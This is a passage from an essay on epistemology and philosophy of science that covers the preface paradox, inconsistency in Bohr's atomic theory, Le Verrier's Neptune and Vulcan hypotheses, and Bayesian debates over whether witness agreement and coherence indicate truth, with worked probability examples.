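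If the criterion is size, we choose the first group and conclude that John was at the scene. If the police trust the camera and John's wife more than anyone else, they will choose the second and start looking for whoever had John's car. So consistency narrows the options to three, but we need another criterion to choose among them. Rescher did have an account of plausibility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coherentism points out that it has no obvious relation to coherence in the traditional sense. There can also be far more than three options. Twenty unrelated disagreements between two witnesses give 2²⁰ maximal consistent groups, more than a million.

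### The preface paradox

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, gave a reason to doubt that we should always try to get rid of a contradiction. Authors often take responsibility in the preface for the errors that remain in their book. An author who sincerely writes this believes each claim in the book, and also believes that at least one of them is false. Those beliefs can't all be true. Yet if readers found mistakes in all her earlier books, she would be foolish to think that this one has none.

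Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, each 99 percent likely to be true. The probability that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the author should think the book probably contains a mistake. With 459 such claims, the probability of at least one mistake passes 99 percent, and she has as much reason to believe the preface as anything else in the book.

To become consistent, she would have to claim that the book has no errors, which is very unlikely, or give up some of her claims without knowing which ones are false. Makinson tentatively concluded that each of her beliefs is rational but that the whole set is not. He admitted that this might be unwelcome, since she would have to change her beliefs to make the set rational, and he did not say which ones to change.

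In *Dr. Truthlove*, Easwaran (2015) takes the opposite view, which he also defended with Branden Fitelson. He judges a set of beliefs only by how many are true and how many are false. Each true belief adds R points to the set's score and each false one subtracts W points, where W is at least as large as R. One set is clearly worse than another if it scores lower in some possible situations and higher in none.

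Suppose that exactly one of John, Bill and Carl committed the robbery, and that we have no reason to suspect one more than another. Someone believes that John didn't do it, that Bill didn't do it, that Carl didn't do it, and that one of the three did. If each true belief earns R points and each false one loses W, this person scores 3R − W whoever is guilty, because three of the beliefs are true and one is false. A more cautious person who believes only that one of the three did it always scores R. If W is less than 2R, the inconsistent person always does better. Easwaran proves that in this case no other set of beliefs always does at least as well as the inconsistent one and sometimes better.

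A two-thirds probability is weak grounds for believing a suspect innocent, but the result also holds with more suspects. With 100 equally likely suspects, a person who believes each of them innocent is right 99 times and wrong once. Having no belief about any of them is better only if avoiding one false belief matters more than having 99 true ones.

A direct contradiction is different, because someone who believes both that John did it and that he didn't is sure to get one right and one wrong, and scores R − W. If a wrong belief lowers her score more than a right one raises it, she would do better to believe neither. Easwaran therefore requires any two beliefs to be consistent with each other, but doesn't require the whole set to be consistent. This agrees with the limit of (m − 1)/m, which is 1/2 for two claims and 99/100 for a hundred.

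Other philosophers, including Dana Nelkin and Sharon Ryan, have argued that rational beliefs must be consistent as a whole. The best reason to worry about Easwaran's scoring is that it treats beliefs as separate items, while people also use them together as premises. If an argument needs all 100 of the book's claims, we can be only 37 percent sure that its premises are all true, even though each one is well supported. Makinson himself concluded in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) that combining uncertain conclusions is unreliable. A reader can safely consult an inconsistent reference book for one fact at a time, but the preface paradox does much less to excuse inconsistency in a theory whose conclusions depend on all its parts at once.

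### Bohr's atom

Physicists have knowingly used contradictory assumptions and made great progress with them. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons in an atom circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and give off light only when they jump from one orbit to another. He could then calculate the wavelengths of hydrogen's light very accurately, using quantities that physicists had already measured in other ways. But according to the classical theory of electricity and magnetism, any charged particle moving in a circle constantly gives off light, so an electron would lose energy, spiral inward and hit the nucleus almost at once. Bohr couldn't explain why this didn't happen, and he and his colleagues went on using the classical theory for other purposes.

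The philosopher Imre Lakatos described Bohr's work as "a research programme progressing on inconsistent foundations". Others deny that it was inconsistent. Thomas Bartelborth argued that Bohr needed only the idea of electric charge and the law of attraction between charges, which don't conflict with stable orbits. In 1923 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, still called Bohr's work a "consistent theory". Peter Vickers, in *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, thinks the dispute is mostly about what counts as part of "Bohr's theory". The theory contradicts itself if we include all of classical electromagnetism, but if we leave that out, the same contradiction becomes a conflict between two theories. So the number of contradictions within a theory also depends on what we include in it.

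Vickers asks instead what physicists believed and how they reasoned. They noticed the conflict immediately, and those who took Bohr's orbits seriously came to regard the classical theory as an approximation to a theory nobody had found yet. They still used it in calculations, but were careful about which conclusions they trusted and checked them against experiments. Nobody used the contradiction to prove absurd conclusions, because a physicist who reaches a contradiction stops and goes back over the reasoning.

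Some contradictions do even less harm. In 1882 Gustav Kirchhoff derived a formula for the brightness of light that has passed through a hole in a screen. He assumed that the light in the hole behaves as if there were no screen, and that there is no light immediately behind the screen. Ten years later Henri Poincaré noted that the formula's results contradict both assumptions. Physicists kept the formula, which works very well farther from the screen. Kirchhoff had also assumed that the screen was infinitely thin and completely opaque, so everyone knew from the start that his assumptions weren't strictly true. Vickers thinks that scientists have to change something when claims they really believe contradict each other, but probably not when the claims are simplifications.

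Bohr's case falls somewhere in between, and the strict view was right about it in the end. By 1926 physicists had replaced his theory with quantum mechanics, in which electrons do not follow definite orbits. But if they had rejected it in 1913 because of the contradiction, they would have lost their best guide to quantum mechanics.

### Weighing contradictions against successes

The American philosopher Larry Laudan tried to turn this kind of judgment into a general rule. In his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, he proposed judging a theory by the problems it solves. We add up the importance of the facts it explains and subtract the importance of its anomalies and conceptual problems. A theory has a conceptual problem if it is vague, contradicts itself, or conflicts with another theory that scientists have good reason to accept. A contradiction therefore counts against a theory, but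 the problems the theory solves can outweigh it. Bohr's atom is a good example, because the light from hydrogen was a very important fact to explain.

But the rule has the same weakness as ECHO, since someone has to decide what counts as one problem and how much each matters. Replying to his critics in *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan (1981) acknowledged that his approach still needed "unambiguous criteria" for both.

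Lavoisier believed that all acids contain oxygen, so he couldn't explain why hydrochloric acid, a compound of hydrogen and chlorine, is an acid. Justus von Liebig's theory defined acids by their hydrogen instead. According to *Laudan's Problem Solving Model*, Liebig's theory had three major conceptual problems and Lavoisier's had only this one, yet chemists preferred Liebig's from 1840 to 1885. The paper presents this as a counterexample to Laudan's rule for choosing between theories. Laudan could reply that Lavoisier's single problem deserves more weight than Liebig's three, or that Liebig's theory explained more facts. Either may be true, but if we set the weights only after we know which theory the chemists chose, we can't use the rule to determine which one they should have chosen.

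### Neptune and Vulcan

A theory's defenders can also try to remove the contradiction. They may resolve it by finding out which claim was wrong or what was missing, or only explain it away with an ad hoc assumption. If the guard saw John at the scene while John's wife saw him at home, we can make both of them right by assuming that John has an identical twin. Finding the twin's birth certificate would resolve the contradiction. Without such evidence, the conflict remains and we have added an unsupported assumption.

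The best-known pair of examples comes from astronomy. By the 1840s Uranus was about a thirtieth of a degree away from where Newton's theory of gravitation predicted, which was far too much to be a measurement error. Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law might fail so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each kept the law and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be and wrote to the Berlin Observatory. On September 23, 1846, the day the letter arrived, Johann Galle found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted position.

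Le Verrier later found a similar problem with Mercury, whose orbit slowly turns around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on it. In 1859 he reported that the orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The modern figure for the excess is 43 seconds of arc per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. He again proposed unknown matter, this time one or more bodies closer to the Sun than Mercury. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault then reported seeing a small dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier accepted it as the missing planet, which became known as Vulcan.

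Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades. During the solar eclipse of 1878, two experienced observers thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm their sightings. Photographs of the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 showed nothing bright enough. Some astronomers suggested a cloud of dust instead. Asaph Hall proposed in 1894 that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016, not 2. He had chosen the number to fit Mercury's orbit, and later work on the Moon's orbit ruled it out. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravitation, general relativity, gives the missing 43 seconds without an unknown planet or an adjustable number.

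When Le Verrier proposed them, the two rescues looked almost the same. Each removed one contradiction by adding one hypothesis, so neither a contradiction count nor a score like ECHO's would have distinguished them. If anything, Vulcan seemed more likely to be right, because the same method had already found Neptune. Vulcan was also an honest proposal, since astronomers could look for the planet, but it turned out not to exist.

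Newton's theory together with an unseen planet can't be more probable than Newton's theory alone, because the extra claim could be false. Adding the planet therefore needed support from evidence, which Galle's search provided. Suppose that an undiscovered planet lay somewhere along the zodiac, the band of sky where the planets move, but had nothing to do with Uranus's strange motion. The chance that it would be within one degree of Le Verrier's position is 2 in 360, or 1 in 180. If his explanation was right, finding a planet there was quite likely. Galle's discovery thus favored Le Verrier's explanation by a likelihood ratio of more than 100. The ratio would be even higher without the assumption that there was some planet to find either way.

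By contrast, the evidence counted against Vulcan. Suppose that each of three searches had an 80 percent chance of finding Vulcan if it existed, and that the searches were conditionally independent. Each failure then multiplies the odds that Vulcan exists by 0.2. If the odds were even at first, three failures reduce them to 0.008 to 1, a probability of less than 1 percent. Believers could avoid this by proposing a smaller Vulcan or a swarm of bodies too faint to see, but a search can't support a hypothesis that no search could refute.

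Other evidence for Neptune soon followed. Within weeks of its discovery, William Lassell found its moon Triton, whose motion allowed astronomers to measure the planet's mass without using Uranus. They also found that astronomers at Jérôme Lalande's observatory had recorded Neptune as a star in 1795. These checks showed that Le Verrier's resolution was right about the main point but wrong about some details. He had put the planet's average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, when it is about 30.

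Existing evidence can also support an added claim. In 1913 the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected to Bohr's account of the light from helium atoms that have lost one electron. Bohr's formula implied that a certain constant should be exactly 4 times as large for helium as for hydrogen, but Fowler's measurements gave 4.0016. Bohr answered that he had simplified the calculation by treating the nucleus as if it never moved. The electron pulls on the nucleus too, and a hydrogen nucleus moves more than a helium nucleus because it is lighter. When he corrected for this, the ratio was 4.00163. Like Le Verrier, he had added a claim to remove a conflict, but physicists already knew the masses used in the correction from other experiments, so he could not have chosen them to fit Fowler's result.

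## Why should agreement between weak sources count as evidence?

Bohr could answer Fowler with measurements that physicists already trusted. Detectives and historians often have to work with sources they would not trust individually, yet they become confident when several of these sources agree.

In 1946 C. I. Lewis explained why agreement between weak sources can count as evidence. He imagined several untrustworthy witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. Someone making up a story has a huge number to choose from, so two people doing this independently will rarely choose the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large collection. Witnesses who tell the truth will agree without any luck, because they are all describing the same event.

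Suppose one of 100 equally likely suspects, including John, committed a robbery. Each witness has a 20 percent chance of telling the truth about who did it. Otherwise he picks a name at random from all 100, so he may still name the robber by luck. If John is guilty, the chance that a witness names him is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/100 = 0.208. If John is innocent, a witness can name him only by picking at random, so the chance is 0.8 × 1/100 = 0.008.

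The likelihood ratio is 0.208/0.008, or 26. One report therefore raises the odds of John's guilt from 1:99 to 26:99, a probability of 20.8 percent, so he is still probably innocent. A second independent report multiplies the odds by 26 again, to 676:99, a probability of 87.2 percent. A third raises the probability to 99.4 percent.

Agreement is weaker evidence when there are fewer ways to be wrong. With only two suspects, the same witnesses would raise the probability of John's guilt from 50 percent to 60 percent with one report and 69 percent with two. Agreement is stronger evidence when the reports are more detailed. Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, describes two witnesses who both say that the robber was a red-headed man in his forties, of normal height, in a blue leather jacket and green shoes. Another two both say only that he was a man in a blue leather jacket. Both pairs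 agree completely, but the first pair's agreement is more striking, because people who were guessing would be unlikely to invent all the same details.

### When witnesses copy each other

Lewis's argument works only if the witnesses are independent. If it worked without independence, he wrote, unreliable people who met to make their stories match would be "working in the interest of truth".

If the second witness simply repeats what the first one said, he will name John whether or not John is guilty. His report adds nothing, and the probability stays at 20.8 percent, however many others repeat the name after him. In general, with H for John's guilt and E₁ and E₂ for the two reports, the second report multiplies the odds by

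P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not-H)

This compares how likely the second witness is to agree with the first if John is guilty and if John is innocent. The next table shows what happens if the second witness might copy the first but otherwise reports independently.

| Chance that the second witness copies | Second report multiplies the odds by | Probability that John did it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 87.2% |
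| 1% | 12 | 76.0% |
| 10% | 2.7 | 41.3% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 23.9% |
| 100% | 1 | 20.8% |

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, points out that when one report slightly influences another, their agreement is weaker evidence but still evidence. The loss can be large, though. If John is innocent, an independent second witness has a 0.8 percent chance of naming him. A 1 percent chance that the second witness copies the first more than doubles that figure, and so cuts the value of the second report by more than half.

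### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

Now suppose the witnesses never know who did it and always pick a name at random. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of naming John whether he is guilty or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The probability of his guilt stays at 1 percent even if all of them name him.

Lewis, who was mainly interested in memory, accepted this. He was a weak foundationalist because he held that remembering something must give us at least a slight reason to think it happened. If it gave none, the agreement of our memories would be no better evidence than the coherence of a novel.

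BonJour disagreed, arguing in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* that Lewis's own example shows that the witnesses need no initial credibility. As long as they are independent, he wrote, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as "the only available explanation", even if all of them are known to be habitual liars. Much of the case for his coherentism depended on this claim.

In 1997 the philosopher Michael Huemer proved that, on a natural reading of BonJour's claim, it is false. The proof makes two assumptions:

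- The reports are conditionally independent, so P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H), and the same holds with not-H in place of H.
- Each report is worthless by itself, so P(H | E₁) = P(H) and P(H | E₂) = P(H).

The rest is short:

1. By Bayes's theorem, P(E₁ | H) = P(H | E₁) × P(E₁) / P(H). Because the first report is worthless, P(H | E₁) equals P(H) and the two cancel, which leaves P(E₁ | H) = P(E₁).
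2. The report doesn't change the probability of John's innocence either, so by the same reasoning P(E₁ | not-H) = P(E₁). The first witness is equally likely to name John whether he is guilty or innocent.
3. The same holds for the second witness.
4. By conditional independence, P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁) × P(E₂), and P(E₁ and E₂ | not-H) is also P(E₁) × P(E₂).
5. The likelihood ratio for the two reports together is therefore 1, and P(H | E₁ and E₂) = P(H).

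If two people each guess a culprit at random from 100 names, the chance that both name John is 1 in 10,000. BonJour was right that such agreement is surprising, but the chance is the same whether or not John is guilty, so his guilt would not explain why they agree.

Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different facts. In his example, Helen says that Robert has a gun and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. The two claims fit together well, since professional criminals are more likely to own guns. But if neither report is evidence for its own claim, and neither depends on anything else, hearing both does not change the probability that both claims are true.

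Lewis was right about this, but Olsson shows that it also matters a great deal how credible the sources are. Lewis thought it hardly mattered, as long as they had some credibility. If each witness has a 1 percent chance of telling the truth instead of 20 percent, two agreeing reports raise the probability of John's guilt to only 3.9 percent. We would need ten such witnesses to be as confident as we are with two of the better ones. If a witness always tells the truth, we don't need a second one. So if we know only that our sources are better than worthless, we can't say how much agreement is enough.

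Olsson and Shogenji found that Lewis had to assume the principle of indifference to get the strong link he needed between agreement and truth. This principle assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favor any of them.

### What does "no credibility" mean?

The proof refutes BonJour only if he meant the same thing by "no credibility" as Huemer and Olsson, who mean that a report leaves the probability of what it says unchanged. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), thinks he did not. On Roche's reading, a report has no credibility for BonJour if it leaves us undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that what it says is true.

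Suppose there are ten suspects, and a witness is equally likely to be someone who always tells the truth or someone who always lies. A liar names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If John is guilty, the chance that the witness names him is 1/2. If John is innocent, it is 1/2 × 1/9, or 1/18. The likelihood ratio is 9, so one report raises the probability of John's guilt from 10 percent to 50 percent. The report is good evidence even though we have no idea whether to believe the witness. If a second witness of the same kind independently agrees, the probability rises to 90 percent. A witness would be worthless in the sense of the proof only if he were nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

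BonJour's remark about habitual liars is partly right on this reading. Suppose each witness lies 95 percent of the time, and lies by naming one of 99 innocent suspects at random. One report that John is guilty raises the probability of his guilt from 1 percent to 5 percent, and four agreeing reports raise it to 88 percent. But if the witnesses always lie, a report that John is guilty proves that he is innocent.

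Olsson objected in 2005 that this gives every report some credibility before we compare it with the others, and BonJour's theory was supposed to work without such credibility. Roche answers that credibility is not the same as justification. He adapts BonJour's example of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think he is one. If Norman believes the President is in New York, his belief is strong evidence of where the President is, but Norman has no justification for holding it. A coherentist can therefore accept that single beliefs have credibility and still hold that only other beliefs can justify them.

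McGrew (2015), in *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism*, makes much the same distinction. The claim that every ball in a bag has an even number on it supports the claim that the next ball won't be a three, and no coherentist has to deny this. She adds that the debate takes it as given that the witnesses made their reports, as a foundationalist would. So the proof doesn't refute coherentism, and a case where agreeing witnesses are convincing doesn't support it. On either reading, sources must carry some information before their agreement can count as evidence, as Lewis said.

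### Changing the assumptions

Huemer later decided that a coherentist could reject his proof's assumptions. Huemer (2011) explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* that the point of requiring independence was to exclude witnesses who copy. To exclude them, it is enough that the second witness is more likely to agree with the first if John is guilty than if he is innocent, which means that the second report multiplies the odds of guilt by more than 1.

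Reports can be evidence together even when none of them is evidence alone. Suppose John is as likely to be guilty as not. If he is guilty, he controls both witnesses and tosses a coin to decide whether both will accuse him or neither will. If he is innocent, each witness tosses his own coin to decide whether to accuse him. Each witness has an even chance of accusing John in either case, so one witness's accusation, considered alone, doesn't change the probability that John is guilty. But the chance that both accuse him is 1/2 if he is guilty and 1/4 if he is innocent, so two accusations raise the probability of his guilt to 2/3.

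Unfortunately, if neither witness accuses John, the probability of his guilt also rises to 2/3. Huemer points out that his revised condition always has this effect when each report is worthless by itself. To avoid it, he also redefines a worthless report as one that leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness doesn't make the same claim. With both changes, agreement can raise the probability of John's guilt without the witnesses' silence having to raise it too.

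But the new definition still gives a single report some credibility. Suppose the first witness accuses John. If the second does too, the probability of John's guilt rises above its starting value, and if he doesn't, it returns to that value. The probability after the first report alone is an average of these two, so it must already be higher than it was before anyone spoke. The first report was therefore evidence by itself, which BonJour hoped not to need.

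Conditional independence is also hard to give up, since much of how statisticians and computer scientists use probability depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coherentism concludes that this defense saves the theory by separating it from standard practice. Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, himself admitted that it is no clearer how a coherentist could justify the weaker condition than the original ones, and he still does not find coherentism plausible.

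*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) offers another way around the proof by showing that its result does not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. Suppose there are 100 suspects, and each witness has a 1 percent chance of being a truth-teller and a 99 percent chance of being a liar who names an innocent man at random. If two such witnesses name John, the probability that he is guilty stays at 1 percent. Now suppose both add that the robber's bag was green, when it could have been any of ten colors and a liar would pick one at random. If John is guilty, both witnesses are telling the truth and are sure to agree on the color, whereas if he is innocent, both are lying and agree only by luck. The matching color therefore raises the probability of his guilt to about 9 percent. This increase still depends on each report being slight evidence about the color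 of the bag.

### Noticing that reports agree

Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the proof but disputes what it shows. One night he saw an odd shadow in his son's room, looked again and dismissed it. A day later the boy, who was about two, said something like "snake" while playing. A few days after that, his six-year-old daughter said she saw a snake. His children often pretended to see animals, so no single event made him suspicious. Then he connected the three, searched the room and found a snake.

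The proof shows that agreement can support a claim only if the individual reports support it too. Poston argues that the proof doesn't establish whether the agreement or the individual support has to come first. A report may become relevant for us only once we notice that it agrees with others.

This describes well how people often come to believe things, but it is a less convincing account of what the evidence is worth. Suppose the children were exactly as likely to say "snake" whether or not there was one in the house, and nothing else connected their remarks. Then the coincidence gave him no reason to search. If they were a little more likely to say it when there was a snake, each remark was already weak evidence, though he did not notice this until he put the remarks together.

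According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Poston also argues that BonJour's claim fails only because of the probabilistic framework, and that Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence doesn't share the problem. ECHO, Thagard's model of that theory, doesn't use conditional probabilities, so the proof doesn't apply to it. But ECHO still gives each report some credibility of its own through data priority, so a hypothesis that explains just one witness's report already gains a little activation. And because activations aren't probabilities, a high activation shows only that a hypothesis fits with the rest. We would need another argument to show that it is probably true.

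### From witnesses to theories

For a theory, the "reports" are separate lines of evidence. Jean Perrin, for example, argued for atoms by pointing out that several very different ways of counting molecules gave similar answers. If a theory is false, unrelated experiments will rarely all go wrong in ways that support it.

The claims within a theory are not independent reports of this kind, since its author can choose them to fit together. Lewis excluded the novelist and the "theorist whose enthusiasm runs away with his judgment" for this reason. Even our memories may not be independent of each other. Huemer notes in his review that someone who remembers one thing, rightly or wrongly, is more likely to remember other things that fit with it.

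Lines of evidence from different people can also be dependent, so that a single error can produce all the agreement between them. Two teams that analyze the same survey will both be misled if the survey left out the poor. Three detectives who use the same slow clock to time a robbery will all get the same wrong time. Experiments by scientists who never met may agree because the person writing a review picked the ones that support her view.

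Independent lines of evidence may concern closely related facts. Helen and Peter can be independent witnesses even though guns and crime are correlated, as long as neither witness influences the other and nothing else misleads both.

A shared source of error does more damage as the number of reports grows. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone has given all the original witnesses the same name, picked at random from the 100 suspects. Otherwise, the witnesses are independent and each tells the truth 20 percent of the time. The table shows the probability that John is guilty when every witness names him.

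| Witnesses who name John | Certainly independent | 1% chance of a shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| 2 | 87.2% | 72.6% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 16.5% |

If the witnesses might share a source, the third and fourth witnesses' testimony makes John's guilt less likely. Witnesses this unreliable should disagree most of the time. Even if John is guilty, four independent witnesses would all name him only about 1 time in 530, so when all four do, the most likely explanation is that someone told them what to say.

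The effect is much weaker with better witnesses. If each told the truth 80 percent of the time, four who agreed would still make John's guilt about 98 percent likely, because we would expect good witnesses to agree. So when weak lines of evidence all agree, without the conflicts we would expect from their quality, we should look for a common cause before counting them.

Some kinds of dependence make agreement stronger evidence. If the second witness dislikes the first and would gladly expose him as a liar, he is less likely than a stranger to support a false accusation. Similarly, a result that supports a theory counts for more if it comes from a laboratory that was trying to refute the theory.

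## Does a more coherent theory have a higher chance of being true?

Lewis's witnesses all tell the same story, so we can see that they agree without measuring anything. But a theory makes many different claims, which may fit together well or badly. To find out whether theories whose claims fit together better are more likely to be true, we first need a numerical measure of that fit.

The probability that all the claims are true is not a good measure of their coherence, because it gives the wrong answer in simple cases. In the robbery example with 100 equally likely suspects, if two witnesses both say "John did it", the probability that both are right is 1 percent. It is also 1 percent if one says "John or James did it" and the other says "John or Mary did it", because both are right only if John did it. Yet the first two witnesses clearly agree better. A measure of coherence has to compare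 the joint probability with something else, and philosophers disagree about what.

### Overlap and Shogenji's ratio

David Glass and Erik Olsson independently proposed measuring relative overlap in 2002. We divide the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one of them is:

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

This measure is 0 if the claims can't be true together and 1 if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. The two witnesses who name John score 1. The other two score 1/3, because three suspects fit at least one of their statements and only John fits both.

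Tomoji Shogenji's measure, from 1999, divides by what the joint probability would be if the claims had nothing to do with each other:

ratio = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Independent claims score 1 on this ratio, claims that support each other score higher, and claims that count against each other score lower. The witnesses who name John score 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 100, and the other two score 25. Myrvold's measure of how informative two facts are about each other is the logarithm of this ratio, so independent claims score 0 on his measure.

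The two measures agree so far, but they differ in other cases. If a third witness also names John, the overlap remains 1 but the ratio rises to 10,000. If two witnesses both say "John, Paul or Mary did it", the overlap is again 1, but the ratio is only 33. Olsson has suggested that overlap measures how far claims agree, while Shogenji's ratio measures how striking their agreement is.

The measures can even rank two cases in opposite orders. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) describes two imaginary parties. For each party, one witness reports that Mr. A attended and another that Ms. B did. Before the first party, both were likely to go, but B tends to avoid A. Before the second, both were likely to stay at home, but B enjoys A's company.

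| | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A attends | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that B attends if A does | 60% | 50% |
| Chance that B attends if A does not | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that both attend | 54% | 5% |
| Overlap | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Shogenji's ratio | 0.95 | 3.57 |

Overlap is higher for the first party because both guests would probably have gone anyway. Hartmann and Trpin think this result is clearly wrong, since in the first case each report counts slightly against the other. They are right if we want to know whether the parts of a theory support one another.

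But Shogenji's ratio gives odd results too. In another of their examples, it rains in a town half the time. When it rains, 20 percent of people read books and 90 percent wear raincoats. When it doesn't, 10 percent read and 30 percent wear raincoats. In two descriptions of someone in the town, it is raining and she is wearing a raincoat, but she is reading a book in only one of them. Shogenji's ratio is higher with the book (2.0) than without it (1.4), although few people read in any weather. The overlap is lower with the book (0.13) than without it (0.37).

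Both formulas measure only the set as a whole, so they can fail to reflect support between the claims within it. Suppose three claims each have a 50 percent probability of being true, any two have a 30 percent probability of both being true, and all three have a 12.5 percent probability of being true together. Each pair scores 1.2 on Shogenji's ratio, which means the two claims support each other. But the three together score exactly 1, the same as three independent claims would.

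Branden Fitelson, and later Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs, proposed measures of coherence that take every pair of non-overlapping groups of claims in a set, calculate how much the truth of one group raises the probability of the other, and average the results. This is close to BonJour's idea that coherence depends on the number and strength of the connections between beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experiment found that Douven and Meijs's measures and a similar one by William Roche matched people's judgments better than other established measures did. But the number of comparisons grows very quickly. A theory with ten claims needs about 57,000, and one with twenty needs about 3.5 billion.

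Our intuitions about coherence also help much less with large theories. Most people would agree that a set of claims is coherent if the claims support one another in every combination, and incoherent if they count against one another in every combination. Hartmann and Trpin generated 10,000 random sets of probabilities to see how often one of these two cases occurred. It occurred 2,400 times with three claims, 227 times with four, nine times with five, and never with six. Real theories aren't random, but most make more than six claims, which often support one another in some places and conflict in others. Hartmann and Bovens (2005) concluded that coherence has several components and that no single number can combine them, much as BonJour could not say how to weigh his five criteria.

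### Tweety the penguin

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be true. Their example was a detective whose case against a suspect conflicts with his alibi until she learns that he has an identical twin. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a simpler example, in which Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin.

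As with Newton's theory and the unseen planets, though, the added claim can't make the whole story more probable. (Thinking otherwise is the conjunction fallacy.) Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals in a zoo:

- 485 birds that can fly
- 10 penguins
- 5 ostriches
- 485 other animals that can't fly
- 15 bats

The probability that Tweety is a bird that can't fly is 1.5 percent, and the probability that he is a bird that can't fly and a penguin is 1 percent. Adding the claim that he is a penguin explains why he can't fly, but makes the set of claims a third less probable. It also changes the set from very incoherent to coherent, raising Shogenji's ratio, a measure of coherence, from 0.06 to 4.

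Overlap falls from 0.015 to 0.010, but this doesn't make it a better guide here, because adding a claim can never raise overlap. An extra claim can't make it more likely that all the claims are true, or less likely that at least one is. Partly for this reason, most philosophers stopped using overlap as a measure of coherence.

Luc Bovens and Olsson replied to Klein and Warfield in 2002 that we should take all our evidence into account, including the fact that Jane, Carl and Rick made their reports. Suppose each of them is five times as likely to make a report if it is true as if it is false, and their reports are conditionally independent. Let x be the chance of a report if it is false divided by its chance if it is true, so here x is 0.2. Each false claim then multiplies the chance of receiving all the reports by x. If a₀ is the probability, before any reports, that none of the claims is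 false, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on, Bayes's theorem gives

P(all true | reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + …)

The probability that Jane's and Carl's claims are both true is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.97 × 0.2 + 0.015 × 0.04), or about 7 percent. The probability that all three claims are true, after all three reports, is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.005 × 0.2 + 0.97 × 0.04 + 0.015 × 0.008), or about 20 percent. So the larger and more coherent set is now also more probable.

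This answers Klein and Warfield only because Rick's report is new evidence. Suppose nobody had mentioned penguins, and we thought of the idea ourselves to reconcile Jane with Carl. The probability that Tweety is a penguin would be about 5 percent, up from the 1 percent we started with, because the hypothesis explains both reports. That is still lower than the 7 percent probability that Tweety is a bird that can't fly, and there would be a 93 percent probability that either Jane or Carl is wrong.

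Olsson thinks coherence matters only for claims that someone has reported, or that we believe or seem to remember, and calls it a fallacy to apply it to anything else. Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, disagree. They argue that when several theories could explain the same observation, it makes sense to ask which is the most coherent, even though nobody has reported any of them to us. They are probably right that people use the word "coherent" this way. If so, Bovens and Olsson's reply does not help, because when someone only proposes a hypothesis, nobody has reported that it is true.

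### Why no measure always works

No measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more probable, even when the comparison is fair. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology* for sets of claims that come from independent, equally reliable sources and were equally likely to be wholly true before we heard the reports.

Suppose theories S and T each make three claims. Each theory has a 10 percent chance of being wholly true, but they differ in how they are likely to be wrong.

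| Number of false claims | Theory S | Theory T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 10% | 30% |
| Two | 70% | 20% |
| Three | 10% | 40% |

Now an independent source reports each claim. The next table uses the formula from the penguin example to show the probability that each theory is wholly true after the reports. Lower values of x mean better sources.

| x | Theory S | Theory T |
|---|---|---|
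| 0.1 | 85% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| 2/3 | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| 0.8 | 14.7% | 14.9% |

With good sources, three false reports are very unlikely, so the main risk is that a single claim is false, which is three times as likely for T as for S. With poor sources, two false reports are not so unlikely, and S's 70 percent chance of having two false claims counts more heavily against it. Theory S is more probable than T when x is below 2/3, and less probable when x is above it.

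A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, not on who reported them, so it must rank S and T in the same order whatever x is. If it ranks S higher, it is wrong when x is 0.8, and if it ranks T higher, it is wrong when x is 0.2. We can prove this without specifying the measure.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, present the problem as a conflict between four assumptions:

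1. Coherence depends only on probabilities.
2. Coherence applies to sets with several claims.
3. We can always say which of two sets is more coherent, or that they are equally coherent.
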